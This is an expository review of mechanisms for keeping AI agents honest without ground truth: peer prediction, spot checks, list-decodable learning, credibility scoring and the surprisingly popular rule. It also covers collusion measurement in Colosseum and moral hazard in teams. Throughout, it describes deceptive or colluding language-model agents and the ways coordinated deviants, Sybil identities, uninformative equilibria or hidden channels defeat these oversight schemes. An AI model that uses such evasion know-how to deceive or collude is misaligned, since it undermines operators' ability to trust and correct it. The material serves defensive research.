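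Questions with more than two answers need a further change. When people grade essays from 1 to 5, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 often has a peer who would give it a 2. Two graders could then raise their scores by calling all such essays a 1. Shnayder and colleagues' solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, looks at how much more often than chance two answers occur together:

Δ(i, j) = P(one agent finds i and the other finds j) − P(i) × P(j)

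It counts every pair of answers with a positive Δ as a match, so a 1 and a 2 match, and the graders gain nothing by reporting both as the same grade. No pair of strategies earns more than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the items earns strictly less.

But Correlated Agreement can't always tell similar answers apart. If "monkey" and "ape" are positively correlated with the same peer answers, an agent that sees an ape can say "monkey" without lowering its expected score. Shnayder and colleagues examined 104 peer-graded questions from online courses, with 325,523 assessments. The simpler exact-match rule was safe on about a third of the questions with three possible grades and on none with more. Correlated Agreement could separate all the grades on roughly half of the 104 questions. The designer must also know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, as *The Limits of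 Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out, or estimate this from many reports.

### Treating a report as a forecast

Another approach is to derive a forecast of the peer's report from each report and score that forecast. A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on the probabilities it states and what then happens. The rule is proper if stating one's true beliefs gives the highest expected score.

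Suppose an agent believes that there is a 70% chance of rain. If its pay were simply the probability it had given to the actual weather, it would expect 0.58 from saying 70% and 0.70 from saying 100%, so it would exaggerate. The quadratic score removes this temptation:

quadratic score = 2 × (probability stated for what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities)

The agent now expects a score of 0.58 if it says 70%, 0.50 if it says 50% and 0.40 if it says 100%. Misreporting its beliefs always lowers its expected score by the squared distance between the probabilities it states and those it believes.

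An answer that nobody can check can't be scored against the outcome, as a rain forecast can. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed using another agent's report instead, a method they called peer prediction. The agent reports only what it found. The designer works out what an agent with that finding should expect its peer to report, then scores this forecast against the peer's actual report. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first mechanism without verification in which an agent does strictly best by telling the truth when the others do too.

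The designer has to know how the agents' findings are related, which is often unrealistic. Dasgupta and Ghosh got around this problem by using many similar tasks. In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each agent instead gives its own answer and predicts the others' answers. Prelec later developed this idea into the "surprisingly popular" rule for groups whose majority is wrong.

### A worked example with two types

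*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies peer prediction to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. It considers what the agents do as well as what they report.

Their example has two agents, who can be pictured as reviewers of a program that is equally likely to be sound or to contain a bug. If the program is sound, neither reviewer finds a bug, and both are type H. If there is a bug, exactly one reviewer finds it and is type L, while the other is type H. Each reviewer then approves or blocks the release. The human wants both reviewers to approve a sound program and block a faulty one, but each reviewer would always rather approve.

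A reviewer of type H should think that its peer is H with a probability of 2/3 and L with a probability of 1/3. A reviewer of type L knows that its peer is H, because only one of them can find the bug. Putting these beliefs into the quadratic score gives:

| Agent's report | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the peer is honest. An agent of type H has an expected score of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 if it tells the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 if it reports L. An agent of type L scores 1 if it tells the truth and 7/9 if it hides the bug. Lying lowers the expected score of both types by 2/9.

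The designer still has to make the reviewers act on their reports. It tells both to approve if both report H and to block otherwise. It then subtracts from each reviewer's reward whatever that reviewer gains from approving, and makes the reward infinitely bad if either reviewer disobeys. The reviewers can then only maximise their score, so they report honestly and the human always gets the right outcome.

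Bergemann and colleagues generalise this in a peer-discipline proposition. Under this proposition, a designer with at least two agents can get them to carry out any plan they are capable of, provided that rewards are free and unlimited and that agents of different types hold different beliefs about their peers. The designer must know what each type believes. The general formula also uses the true state of the world, so the designer may have to learn that state before rewarding the agents, although the example avoids this.

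These assumptions are strong, and Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. If a diligent reviewer and a careless one have the same expectations about their peer, no score that relies on those expectations could separate them. An operator is also unlikely to know exactly what a language model believes about its teammates.

### Tests on language models

A score may help to detect a deviant agent, but it gives the agent no reason to change unless developers, operators or the agent itself use it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes two ways peer prediction could make language models more honest. Developers can train the models on the scores, or the models can reason about how to maximise them. An operator could also use the scores to choose which models to keep, or to decide what to pay the companies that run them.

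Qiu and colleagues avoid having to know the agents' beliefs by letting a separate model, the expert, estimate the probabilities. The expert first estimates how likely one participant's answer is, given only the question. It then does so again after reading another participant's answer, and the author of that second answer earns:

score = log P(peer's answer, given this answer) − log P(peer's answer)

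If reading an agent's answer raises the probability the expert gives to a peer's answer from 10% to 40%, the agent scores log 4, about 1.4. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the agent loses about 0.7. The theory assumes that an informative answer helps the expert predict the peer's answer even when the peer is wrong, because someone who has solved a problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

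In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, had written the paired answers. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the participants' size, and no access to the correct answers. Training on the scores recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training, and worked better than training on the direct judgments of a model with 7 billion parameters.

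The scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. A model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answers it reads, which help it more if they are honest and mislead it more if they are deceptive. The pattern also held with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

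But the results vary a lot between pairings. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, an honest Qwen2.5-3B outscored a deceptive copy of itself on 80% of questions. When Qwen2.5-3B was the expert for two copies of the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on only 44%, which is less than chance. The results also vary by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Average scores over many mathematics questions may therefore be a useful training signal, but a rule that penalizes a single low score would often penalize an honest agent.

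The results also depended on the proportion of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when they were one of four, but higher when they were two or three of four. With a smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but not reliably when three of the four were. The participants were models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the method would work against current models, which may be better at identifying which answers score well.

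Chen and colleagues tested a method called Peer Elicitation Games. One model writes answers, and several judges built on different base models label each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges, the method splits the answers into two batches and counts the four combinations of verdicts in each batch. The determinant of these counts is:

determinant = (both say "correct") × (both say "incorrect") − (only the first says "correct") × (only the second says "correct")

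For each peer, a judge earns the product of the two batches' determinants, and its total payment is the sum of these amounts. Suppose that in each batch two judges both say "correct" six times and both say "incorrect" twice, and each says "correct" once when the other says "incorrect". Each batch's determinant is 6 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 11, so each judge earns 11 × 11 = 121 from the pairing. If one judge had always said "correct", both products in each determinant would be zero, and it would earn nothing.

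Chen and colleagues prove that with at least two judges and four tasks, honest reporting gives a judge the highest expected payment whatever the others do. But a judge that reversed all its verdicts would earn just as much, because both determinants would become −11 and their product would still be 121. The method therefore rewards informative reports but doesn't ensure that they are true, so Chen and colleagues also keep each judge's policy close to a starting point that they assume is honest.

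The judges learn by adjusting the probabilities of their verdicts, without retraining the underlying models. On several question sets, the method improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat models with 65 billion. These results show that the method can make a group of models' answers more accurate, but they are weak evidence about judges that set out to deceive. The score may also be too noisy for judging individual agents. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that a determinant-based score performed poorly because it was too noisy.

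### Uninformative equilibria

Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but there can be others. In the example of the two reviewers, suppose that agent 1 reports L and agent 2 reports H, whatever they have seen. Given agent 2's report, agent 1 earns 1 by reporting L and would earn only 7/9 by reporting H. Given agent 1's report, agent 2 earns 1/9 by reporting H and would lose 1 by reporting L. Neither can gain by changing its report alone.

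This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports contain no information about the program. The agents block every release, so the human gets the right outcome half the time instead of always. Agent 1 earns 1 every time, more than the average of 2/3 it would earn from honesty.

The agents don't need to take different roles either. If each reports H at random five times out of six, neither can gain by changing, and both earn an average of 2/3, the same as they would by being honest. If looking for bugs took any effort, the agents would be better off reporting at random. Bergemann and colleagues' proposition allows for such outcomes, since it shows only that honest behaviour is one equilibrium.

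The multi-task score weakens this objection. Uninformative equilibria still exist, but agents in them score 0, and honest work scores higher. Experiments with people have given mixed results on how much this matters. Shnayder and colleagues cite one in which people coordinated on uninformative reports and another in which they did not. They note that the participants who stayed honest had many possible answers to choose from, which makes coordination harder.

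Language models learn their behaviour by trial and error during training, so an honest equilibrium helps only if that learning leads to it. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two learners that report one of two findings under the multi-task score. They first considered learners that, in the long run, do as well as the best single strategy would have done. Two such learners can still fail to become honest, because they could agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores the items.

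Feng and colleagues got a better result for a family of learning methods that rely only on the rewards each strategy has accumulated. Once honest reporting has earned both agents more than their other strategies, both become more likely to report honestly, which further increases the rewards for honesty. Under certain conditions, the agents end up either both reporting honestly or both reversing every report. These two outcomes receive the same score, but an operator who knows which finding is more common can tell them apart.

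Bergemann and colleagues describe another design, coupled rewards, which has only one equilibrium. Two agents each choose a number, and the human wants both to choose the true value. Each agent is biased towards a number that is too high or too low. The designer doesn't know the biases but knows a rule that links them, so that a higher bias in one agent means a lower bias in the other.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the biases are always equal and opposite, here +3 and −3. Left alone, the agents choose 13 and 7. The designer makes each agent's reward depend on the gap between the two choices, so that the gap reveals the biases and the reward cancels them. In the only equilibrium, the gap shrinks to a small fraction of the difference between the biases. If that fraction is one tenth, the agents choose 10.3 and 9.7. The designer can bring both choices as close to 10 as desired by making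 the fraction smaller. Penalizing disagreement alone would not work, because the agents could agree on a wrong number.

The design fails if the biases aren't linked in a known way, a case Bergemann and colleagues leave open. It also fails for two copies of a model that share a bias, because they would choose the same wrong number and the gap of zero would provide no information.

### Shortcuts and spot checks

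Agents can also coordinate on something that is easy to see but irrelevant to the question. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade essays by length. The multi-task score doesn't stop this, because the reports still vary from item to item.

Suppose the two agents review items of which 80% are fine and half are long, and both call every long item faulty and every short one fine. They always match on the same item and match half the time on different items, so each earns 0.5. Accurate agents earn 0.32 each and have to check the items. An agent that judged by length while its peer was honest would earn 0, so the shortcut helps only if both agents take it.

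Gao and colleagues prove that for any mechanism that relies only on the agents' reports and does not know in advance how their findings are related, there are situations in which every agent prefers the shortcut to honest work. Copies of one model often make the same arbitrary choices, so they might find a shortcut without the communication that people may need. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem what "independence" between models has to mean for safety methods that rely on it.

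Shnayder and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to take a shortcut if honest findings score higher than any shortcut could. An operator may find this hard to guarantee. With two possible answers, the multi-task score can't exceed 0.5, and the agents that judge by length already earn that much, so honest work can't score higher.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. The operator compares a random share of the reports with trusted answers, pays for accuracy on those, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Each agent then has a reason to work whatever the others do. The necessary share is:

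share of reports to check = (cost of the work) / (extra pay that honest work earns when checked)

If looking at an item takes effort worth 0.05 points, and the operator applies the multi-task score to the trusted answers, an agent earns 0.32 points on a checked report for honest work and 0 for the shortcut. Checking 16% of the reports is then enough to make honest work the better choice, because 16% of 0.32 is just over 0.05.

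Adding peer prediction on the unchecked reports increases the need for checks here, because agents that judge by length would still earn 0.5 on every unchecked report. The operator would have to check 46% of the reports before honest work earned both agents more than the shortcut, and 67% before one agent would gain by giving up the shortcut alone. In a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao and colleagues show that adding peer prediction never lowers the necessary share for any of the mechanisms they examined.

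Xu and colleagues dispute that general conclusion. They compare each peer score with the share of items that would have to be spot-checked to motivate agents equally well. In their simulation, 50 agents each labelled 50 items, with five agents per item. When the agents put in moderate effort, Correlated Agreement motivated them almost as well as checking 50% of the items, and output agreement motivated them as well as checking more than 60%.

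Output agreement did so well, even though blind agents can easily defeat it, because Xu and colleagues assume that agents report whatever they find and decide only how hard to work. They measure how well a score responds when one agent puts in less effort while the others carry on. Gao and colleagues ask what happens if all the agents change together. Peer scores can therefore save an operator many checks while most agents are working honestly, but they can't reveal when a whole group has moved to a shortcut.

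## What can be done when most agents deviate?

Suppose ten agents answer a question whose only possible answers are A and B. Four say A and six say B. If A is right, the four are honest and the six are deviants. If B is right, the reverse is true. If the deviants imitate honest agents perfectly, with equally convincing explanations and the same occasional mistakes, the operator receives the same ten reports in both cases. A rule that uses only the reports must then give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem, because the rule would then be wrong half the time in each case.

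A majority vote picks B, which makes sense if the operator has reason to think that most agents are honest, but that belief comes from outside the reports. Asking more questions doesn't help either, because deviants can make up a whole set of consistent false answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives an example in which people rate a collection of items. The dishonest raters behave exactly like the honest ones, except that they shuffle the items and give each one the ratings that belong to another. Both groups are equally consistent, so only someone who knows the quality of at least a few items can tell which group is honest.

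### Checking a small sample

An operator may need to judge only a few items personally. Steinhardt and colleagues study a setting in which n raters score n items and the operator wants to find the best ones. At least a share α of the raters are reliable, meaning they broadly agree with the operator about which items are better and make independent errors. The rest can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

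Reliable raters agree with one another, so if they make up at least a share α of all raters, they form a group of at least that size. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large. If 40% of the raters are reliable, there are at most two such groups, so the operator has to choose between them instead of judging every rater.

This choice can take little work. Suppose the two groups disagree on many yes-or-no questions, and the honest group is right on 80% of them. If the operator finds the true answers to seven of these questions and backs the group that was right more often, it will choose the honest group about 97% of the time. The number of answers needed does not depend on the number of agents.

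Finding the groups is harder, because each rater scores only a few items and two raters rarely score the same ones. The algorithm therefore estimates a full table of every rater's favourite items, looking for one that fits the known scores and has many similar rows. Each row can contain only a fixed number of favourites, so a rater cannot gain influence by giving half the items top marks. The operator's own scores then show which rows to trust.

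Suppose the operator wants the best share β of the items and will accept an average quality up to ε below that of the true best, with quality measured from 0 to 1. The method succeeds with a probability of 99% if the numbers of scores are at least:

scores from each rater = constant × 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

scores from the operator = constant × log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

The number of scores needed from the operator and from each rater does not depend on how many raters or items there are. Suppose 40% of the raters are reliable, and the operator wants the better half of the items and accepts a loss of 0.2. Leaving out the unknown constants, the formulas give about 160 scores from the operator and 19,500 from each rater. If only 20% of the raters were reliable, the operator would need to provide about 200 scores, and each rater would need to provide eight times as many as before. Steinhardt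 and colleagues think that the raters' number could probably be lower, while the operator's is close to the minimum. The uneven split suits language-model agents because they can produce thousands of ratings more easily than people can.

The operator should score items only after the raters have reported, so that deviants can't behave well on just the items the operator will check. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average quality of the selected items, and deviants could still get a few bad ones through. The method also requires the reliable raters' errors to be independent, but language models' errors often aren't.

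### Keeping a short list of answers

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) apply the same idea to any data of which only a share α is genuine. They study list-decodable learning, in which a method returns a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. Suppose four honest agents count the errors in a document and report 40, 41, 42 and 43, while six deviants report 88, 89, 90, 90, 91 and 92. The median is 88.5, which makes every honest agent appear off by more than 45. A list-decodable method would return both 41.5 and 90, the centres of the two clusters.

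Deviants can shift the honest cluster's centre only slightly if their reports stay close to the honest ones. Reports that are far away form a separate cluster, which adds a candidate to the list without removing the honest one.

The operator still has to choose a candidate from the list. In semi-verified learning, the operator does this using a few data points known to be genuine. In this example, one careful count of the errors would be enough. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points needed to grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the length only doubles the number of checks.

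With earlier methods, the best candidate on such a list could still be quite inaccurate when α was small. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proved that a longer list can reach any accuracy, however many quantities the operator estimates at once. But the list can be very long. If a quarter of the data is genuine and the operator accepts an error of half a standard deviation, the paper's formula gives about 2,200 candidates, again leaving out an unknown constant. For an error of a tenth of a standard deviation, it gives about 10⁸³. The paper also proved that no method can do much better. These results cover only data that follow a bell curve with a known spread, which agents' answers rarely do.

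An operator can apply the basic idea without the mathematics by grouping the answers, keeping every sizeable group, and using the available checks to choose between them. When most agents might be deviant, this is better than discarding the minority answers at the start.

### Answers that agents can check themselves

Some answers are easy to check once someone has found them. If six agents say that 8,051 is prime and a seventh says that it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the seventh is right. The size of the majority doesn't matter, because the check doesn't depend on what the other agents say. The same is true of code that has to pass a test and proofs that a program can verify.

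This may explain part of a result from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports that groups of seven language-model agents could usually solve school mathematics problems with six malicious members, although the classical limit for a group of seven is two. Each agent answered a question, read its neighbours' answers and could then revise its own. The table shows how often agents were right before communicating, and how often the group then reached the right result. The second set of questions tests whether models handle safety properly, which includes not refusing harmless requests.

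| Network | Mathematics: agents right at first | Mathematics: group right | Safety: agents right at first | Safety: group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 63% | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| Star, honest agent at the centre | 64% | 90% | 34% | 90% |
| Star, malicious agent at the centre | 71% | 80% | 23% | 10% |
| Chain | 63% | 70% | 23% | 20% |

The mathematics results are much weaker evidence than they seem. The "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini, and the prompts Zheng and colleagues list are simply requests for a correct solution. If all six malicious agents had been wrong every time, at most 14% of the first answers could have been right. The actual share was at least 63%, so at least 57% of the six agents' answers must have been right. On a typical question, most of the group was already right, and a simple vote might have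 done as well.

The safety results are more interesting because most agents started with a wrong answer. The group usually ended up with the right answer when the honest agent could reach everyone directly, but almost never did when that agent had to go through a weaker one at the centre of the star. One well-placed agent can apparently correct several mistaken ones, but this doesn't show that it could correct agents that deliberately mislead the group. Each result is also based on only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong.

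They then tried giving more weight to confident answers. When agents stated their own confidence, groups got 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions right, but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. A real deviant could claim to be certain, which is how the adversaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment defeated a similar method.

A second version estimated each agent's confidence from its internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The group got every question right in every network, even though only the honest agent had started with the right answers. But the classifier that read the activations had learned from answers the researchers had already marked as right or wrong, so this method relies on a trusted check made in advance. The classifier was right about 84% to 95% of the time on test questions, which suggests that the group's perfect score would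 not last beyond ten questions. The operator also needs access to every agent's internals, including the deviants', which is unrealistic when the agents have different owners.

### Keeping score from outside

When nobody can check the current answer, agents' past results may show which of them to believe. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best way to weight votes if the operator knows how often each agent is right. For yes-or-no questions, the weight of an agent that is right with probability x is:

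weight = log(x / (1 − x))

An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one agent of the first kind outvotes three of the second. Agents that guess get a weight of 0, so they cannot outvote anyone, however many there are. The formula assumes that agents err independently once the right answer is fixed, which is not true of agents that collude.

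In practice the operator has to learn how reliable each agent is. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a system that does this in teams of two honest agents and three adversaries, which had instructions to add subtle errors without revealing themselves. Every agent starts with the same credibility, for example 0.5. After each question, the team gets a reward between −1 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer, then updates its score:

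new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.48 if it was responsible for 40% of a completely wrong answer. After 20 such answers, the score would be 0.22. A coordinating model receives the scores when it combines the agents' answers, so it can give less weight to agents with a bad record.

Under this formula, a free-rider that contributes nothing would keep its initial score forever. Ebrahimi and colleagues' worked examples fit a slightly different rule, which counts only how far an agent's contribution differs from an equal share. In one, the score of an agent with no part in a wrong answer rose from 0.484 to 0.494, while that of an agent with 40% of the responsibility fell from 0.403 to 0.395. Under this second rule, a free-rider would lose credibility when its team did well and gain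 it when the team failed.

Adding credibility scores to the coordinator improved accuracy in almost every condition, with changes ranging from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 51. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 23% to 43% for a team running the small model Llama 3.2, and from 65% to 75.5% for one running Qwen2.5.

The reward, though, came from a stronger model outside the team, GPT-4o mini, which judged the team's final answer and, when the agents communicated, each agent's contribution. The system can therefore withstand a deviant majority only if this judge is competent. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54% when Llama 3.2 judged the Qwen2.5 team instead. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that did not work. A single agent solved 32% of those problems before any communication, but the team with credibility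 scores solved only 12% to 16%. The judge had tests for each problem, and running them would have been more reliable than relying on a model's judgment.

The judge also has to assign blame correctly. In one printed example, the team's answer was wrong. The agent that lost the most credibility had switched to the right answer by the end, while an agent that had given the wrong answer throughout kept its score.

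The adversaries were also less determined than real ones might be. A majority vote did better than credibility scoring on school mathematics, even though three of the five agents were adversaries and could have won every vote by sticking to the same wrong answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, either because honest agents had persuaded them or to hide their intentions.

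If the judge is much stronger than the agents, the operator could have the judge do the task instead, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge. Credibility scoring makes more sense when the true result becomes known later, as with a forecast, or when the operator can check only some of the answers.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another proposal tries to find the correct answer when the majority is wrong, without any outside check. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

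The main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% if it were not. Suppose also that people considered both possibilities equally likely before forming their own opinion. Someone who leans towards yes should then predict that 78% of people will say yes, and someone who leans towards no should predict 66%.

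Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, but 60% say it is. On average, people predict that about 73% will say yes, so yes is less popular than expected and no is more popular. The rule therefore picks no, even though only 40% chose it. This works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others will get the question wrong, whereas those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

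Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. They also proved that it picks the answer best supported by the available evidence if enough people take part and they answer and predict as ideal reasoners would.

Deviants have no reason to meet that condition. Suppose again that four honest agents say A and six deviants say B. The honest agents think that A is obvious and predict that only 20% of the group will say B. The deviants know that they control six votes, so they predict 60%. The average prediction for B is 44%, but B gets 60% of the votes, so the rule picks it.

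In this example the deviants can win without lying about their predictions. If the honest agents suspected them and predicted 70% for B, the average prediction would be 64% and the rule would pick A. But the deviants could then predict 0%, which would lower the average to 28% and make B win again. Predictions are also reports, so the symmetry argument applies to them too.

Prelec and colleagues recognise that someone could help an option win by predicting dishonestly low support for it. They suggest using the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than predicted. That should discourage a lone manipulator, but it could reward a coordinated majority. In the first example, the six deviants predicted the vote exactly and gave the surprisingly popular answer, so they would receive larger rewards than the honest agents for both their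 predictions and their answers.

The surprisingly popular rule may not help much with honest language models either. Ai and colleagues prove that, in their model of a panel, majority voting gives the right answer an expected lead at least as large as the rule does. They argue that language models share fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects in people. But they assume that each agent errs independently and does no worse than chance, so their model leaves out the shared misconceptions against which the rule would help most.

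### Manufactured majorities

A single party can create a deviant majority through a Sybil attack, in which it joins a system under many identities and uses them to outvote the other members. The computer scientist John Douceur described the attack in 2002 and argued that systems without a central authority to vouch for identities can practically never rule it out.

AI agents make it easier for one party to pose as many. Someone who wants to outvote ten independent agents needs only eleven copies of one agent, each with its own account and perhaps a different name and writing style. If the agents have to reach agreement through unsigned messages, five copies are enough that agreement can no longer be guaranteed. Rules that tolerate a certain share of deviant agents therefore protect a system only if something limits how many identities one party can have. A credibility system that starts every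 agent at 0.5 has a related weakness, because an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity.

An organisation that creates all its own agents can count them, and should prevent them from creating extra voters. A shared platform could allow one vote per verified owner instead of one per agent. It could also weight votes by deposit, so that an owner who splits a deposit of 100 among 20 copies still has a total weight of 100, but this lets a rich participant buy a majority. Alternatively, the decision could depend on evidence instead of votes, because a false claim is no harder to disprove when twenty copies of an agent repeat it.

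*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeated claims affect language-model agents. In a meeting-scheduling task, several adversaries kept telling the other agents that a certain participant would be away all week. As the number of adversaries grew, the share of agents that believed them typically rose roughly linearly, while the damage to the overall schedule grew less consistently.

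When the researchers showed every agent a trusted record of the participant's true availability, which nobody could change, the number of cases in which agents accepted the false claim dropped from 8 in 40 to 0 in 40. The adversaries still sent about as many messages as before. All the agents ran GPT-4.1-mini, and stronger models might be harder to mislead even without the record.

### Measuring collusion by its cost

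Colluding agents don't need to be copies or to form a majority. Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to measure what happens when some agents in a cooperative team pursue an aim of their own. The team's task might be to divide up software jobs, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. In each case a formula gives the value of every possible combination of choices, so a program can compare the result with the best one the team could have reached:

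overall regret = value of the best joint result − value of the actual result

This comparison does not depend on what most agents do. Even if every agent joined the scheme, the team would still fall short of the same optimum.

Overall regret doesn't show who benefited, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. They then compare the suspected coalition with everyone else:

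coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If the members of a coalition could each have earned 1 point more and the other agents 4 points more, the coalition advantage is 3. A positive value alone doesn't prove collusion, because the members may have been luckier or more competent.

The two measures can give very different results. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without reducing the team's total. When such a coalition included the agent that distributed medical supplies, it usually gained an advantage, but the team's overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team, so an operator who monitored only the team's performance would not have detected the coalition. Coalitions without that agent were less successful, which gives operators good reason to monitor most closely the agents that control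 shared resources.

### Talk and action

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a team a private channel and told them nothing about colluding. They tested 19 models with and without the channel, using ten versions of the task for each model. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations from 0 for no collusion to 5 for clear collusion.

With the private channel, the average score for the conversations rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no effect on what the agents did. Eleven of the 19 models had a higher coalition advantage with the channel, about as many as one would expect by chance. Private channels therefore seem to make agents talk in ways that look more collusive, without reliably making them act more collusively.

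Even the talk may be more innocent than the score indicates. In one example conversation from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent claims a task that suits its skills, suggests that its partner choose something else and asks to avoid duplicates, which is normal teamwork. A private channel also gives two agents more room to coordinate, and the researchers note that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

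One model, GPT-4.1-mini, seemed to go further. Across 50 versions of the task, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) when it had the private channel. But the researchers picked this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect, which makes an exaggerated result more likely. They call this evidence exploratory.

When Nakamura and colleagues told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models showed a higher coalition advantage, and 15 scored at least one point higher on how collusive their conversations looked. Still, some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't benefit them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi-K2 gained little even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else. Other agents gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. Across models,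 how collusive the conversations looked did not correlate significantly with how much the coalition gained.

An operator who reads only the agents' messages may punish agents for plans they never carried out, and miss agents that collude without discussing it. Skill or luck may also be mistaken for collusion if the operator looks only at results. The evidence is stronger when messages and results both point to the same agents.

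Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents might be colluding because they had set up the private channel. Without that knowledge, an operator of 100 agents would have to examine 4,950 pairs. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs would produce nearly 250 false accusations, even if nobody was colluding. The operator would also need to know the best possible result, which is rarely known outside a simulation. The operator could use the team's usual performance instead, but not if the agents had been colluding from the start.

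Reading private messages can still help. In a further test, two agents had instructions to collude, and a monitor running the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, read their private channel. Whenever it found them dividing tasks between themselves, it reported this on the team's public message board. Over 40 pairs of runs, the average coalition advantage dropped from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor had full access to the channel, and the agents had no other way to talk in private. It would not have caught collusion over a channel the operator didn't know about, like the message board that OpenAI's agents hid in filenames.

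## How can a free-rider be found when every agent does different work?

In a software team where every agent has a different job, the operator can't compare one tester with another and may see only whether the feature shipped. Economists call this moral hazard in teams, because the members choose how hard to work but others see only the joint result. Holmstrom (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that in such teams, as Rasmusen (1987) states the theorem, no contract that divides all of the output among the members can get them to choose the efficient levels of effort.

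The four-agent public goods game shows why. Suppose the agents see only the final pot and can agree in advance on any way of dividing it. The pot is 128 if everyone gives 20 tokens and 96 if one agent keeps its tokens. An agent is deterred from keeping its tokens only if its payment is at least 20 lower when the pot is 96 than when it is 128. Nobody can tell who held back, so this must hold for all four agents, and their payments must fall by at least 80 in total. But the pot falls by only 32, so if the agents always pay out the whole pot, at least one of them gains by free-riding.

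Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* give the general argument. At the efficient level of effort, each agent would need to receive the full value of any extra output it produces, but several agents can't all receive the full value of the same output. Border notes that this argument covers only payment rules without sudden jumps. Rules with jumps need a separate proof, though the example above already allows for them.

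### Penalizing the whole team

In Holmstrom's solution, an outsider promises each agent 32 tokens if the pot reaches 128 and keeps the whole pot if it doesn't. A free-rider would then end with its own 20 tokens instead of 32, so each agent does better by contributing if the other three do. The outsider, which could be the organisation that runs the agents, doesn't need to know who held back.

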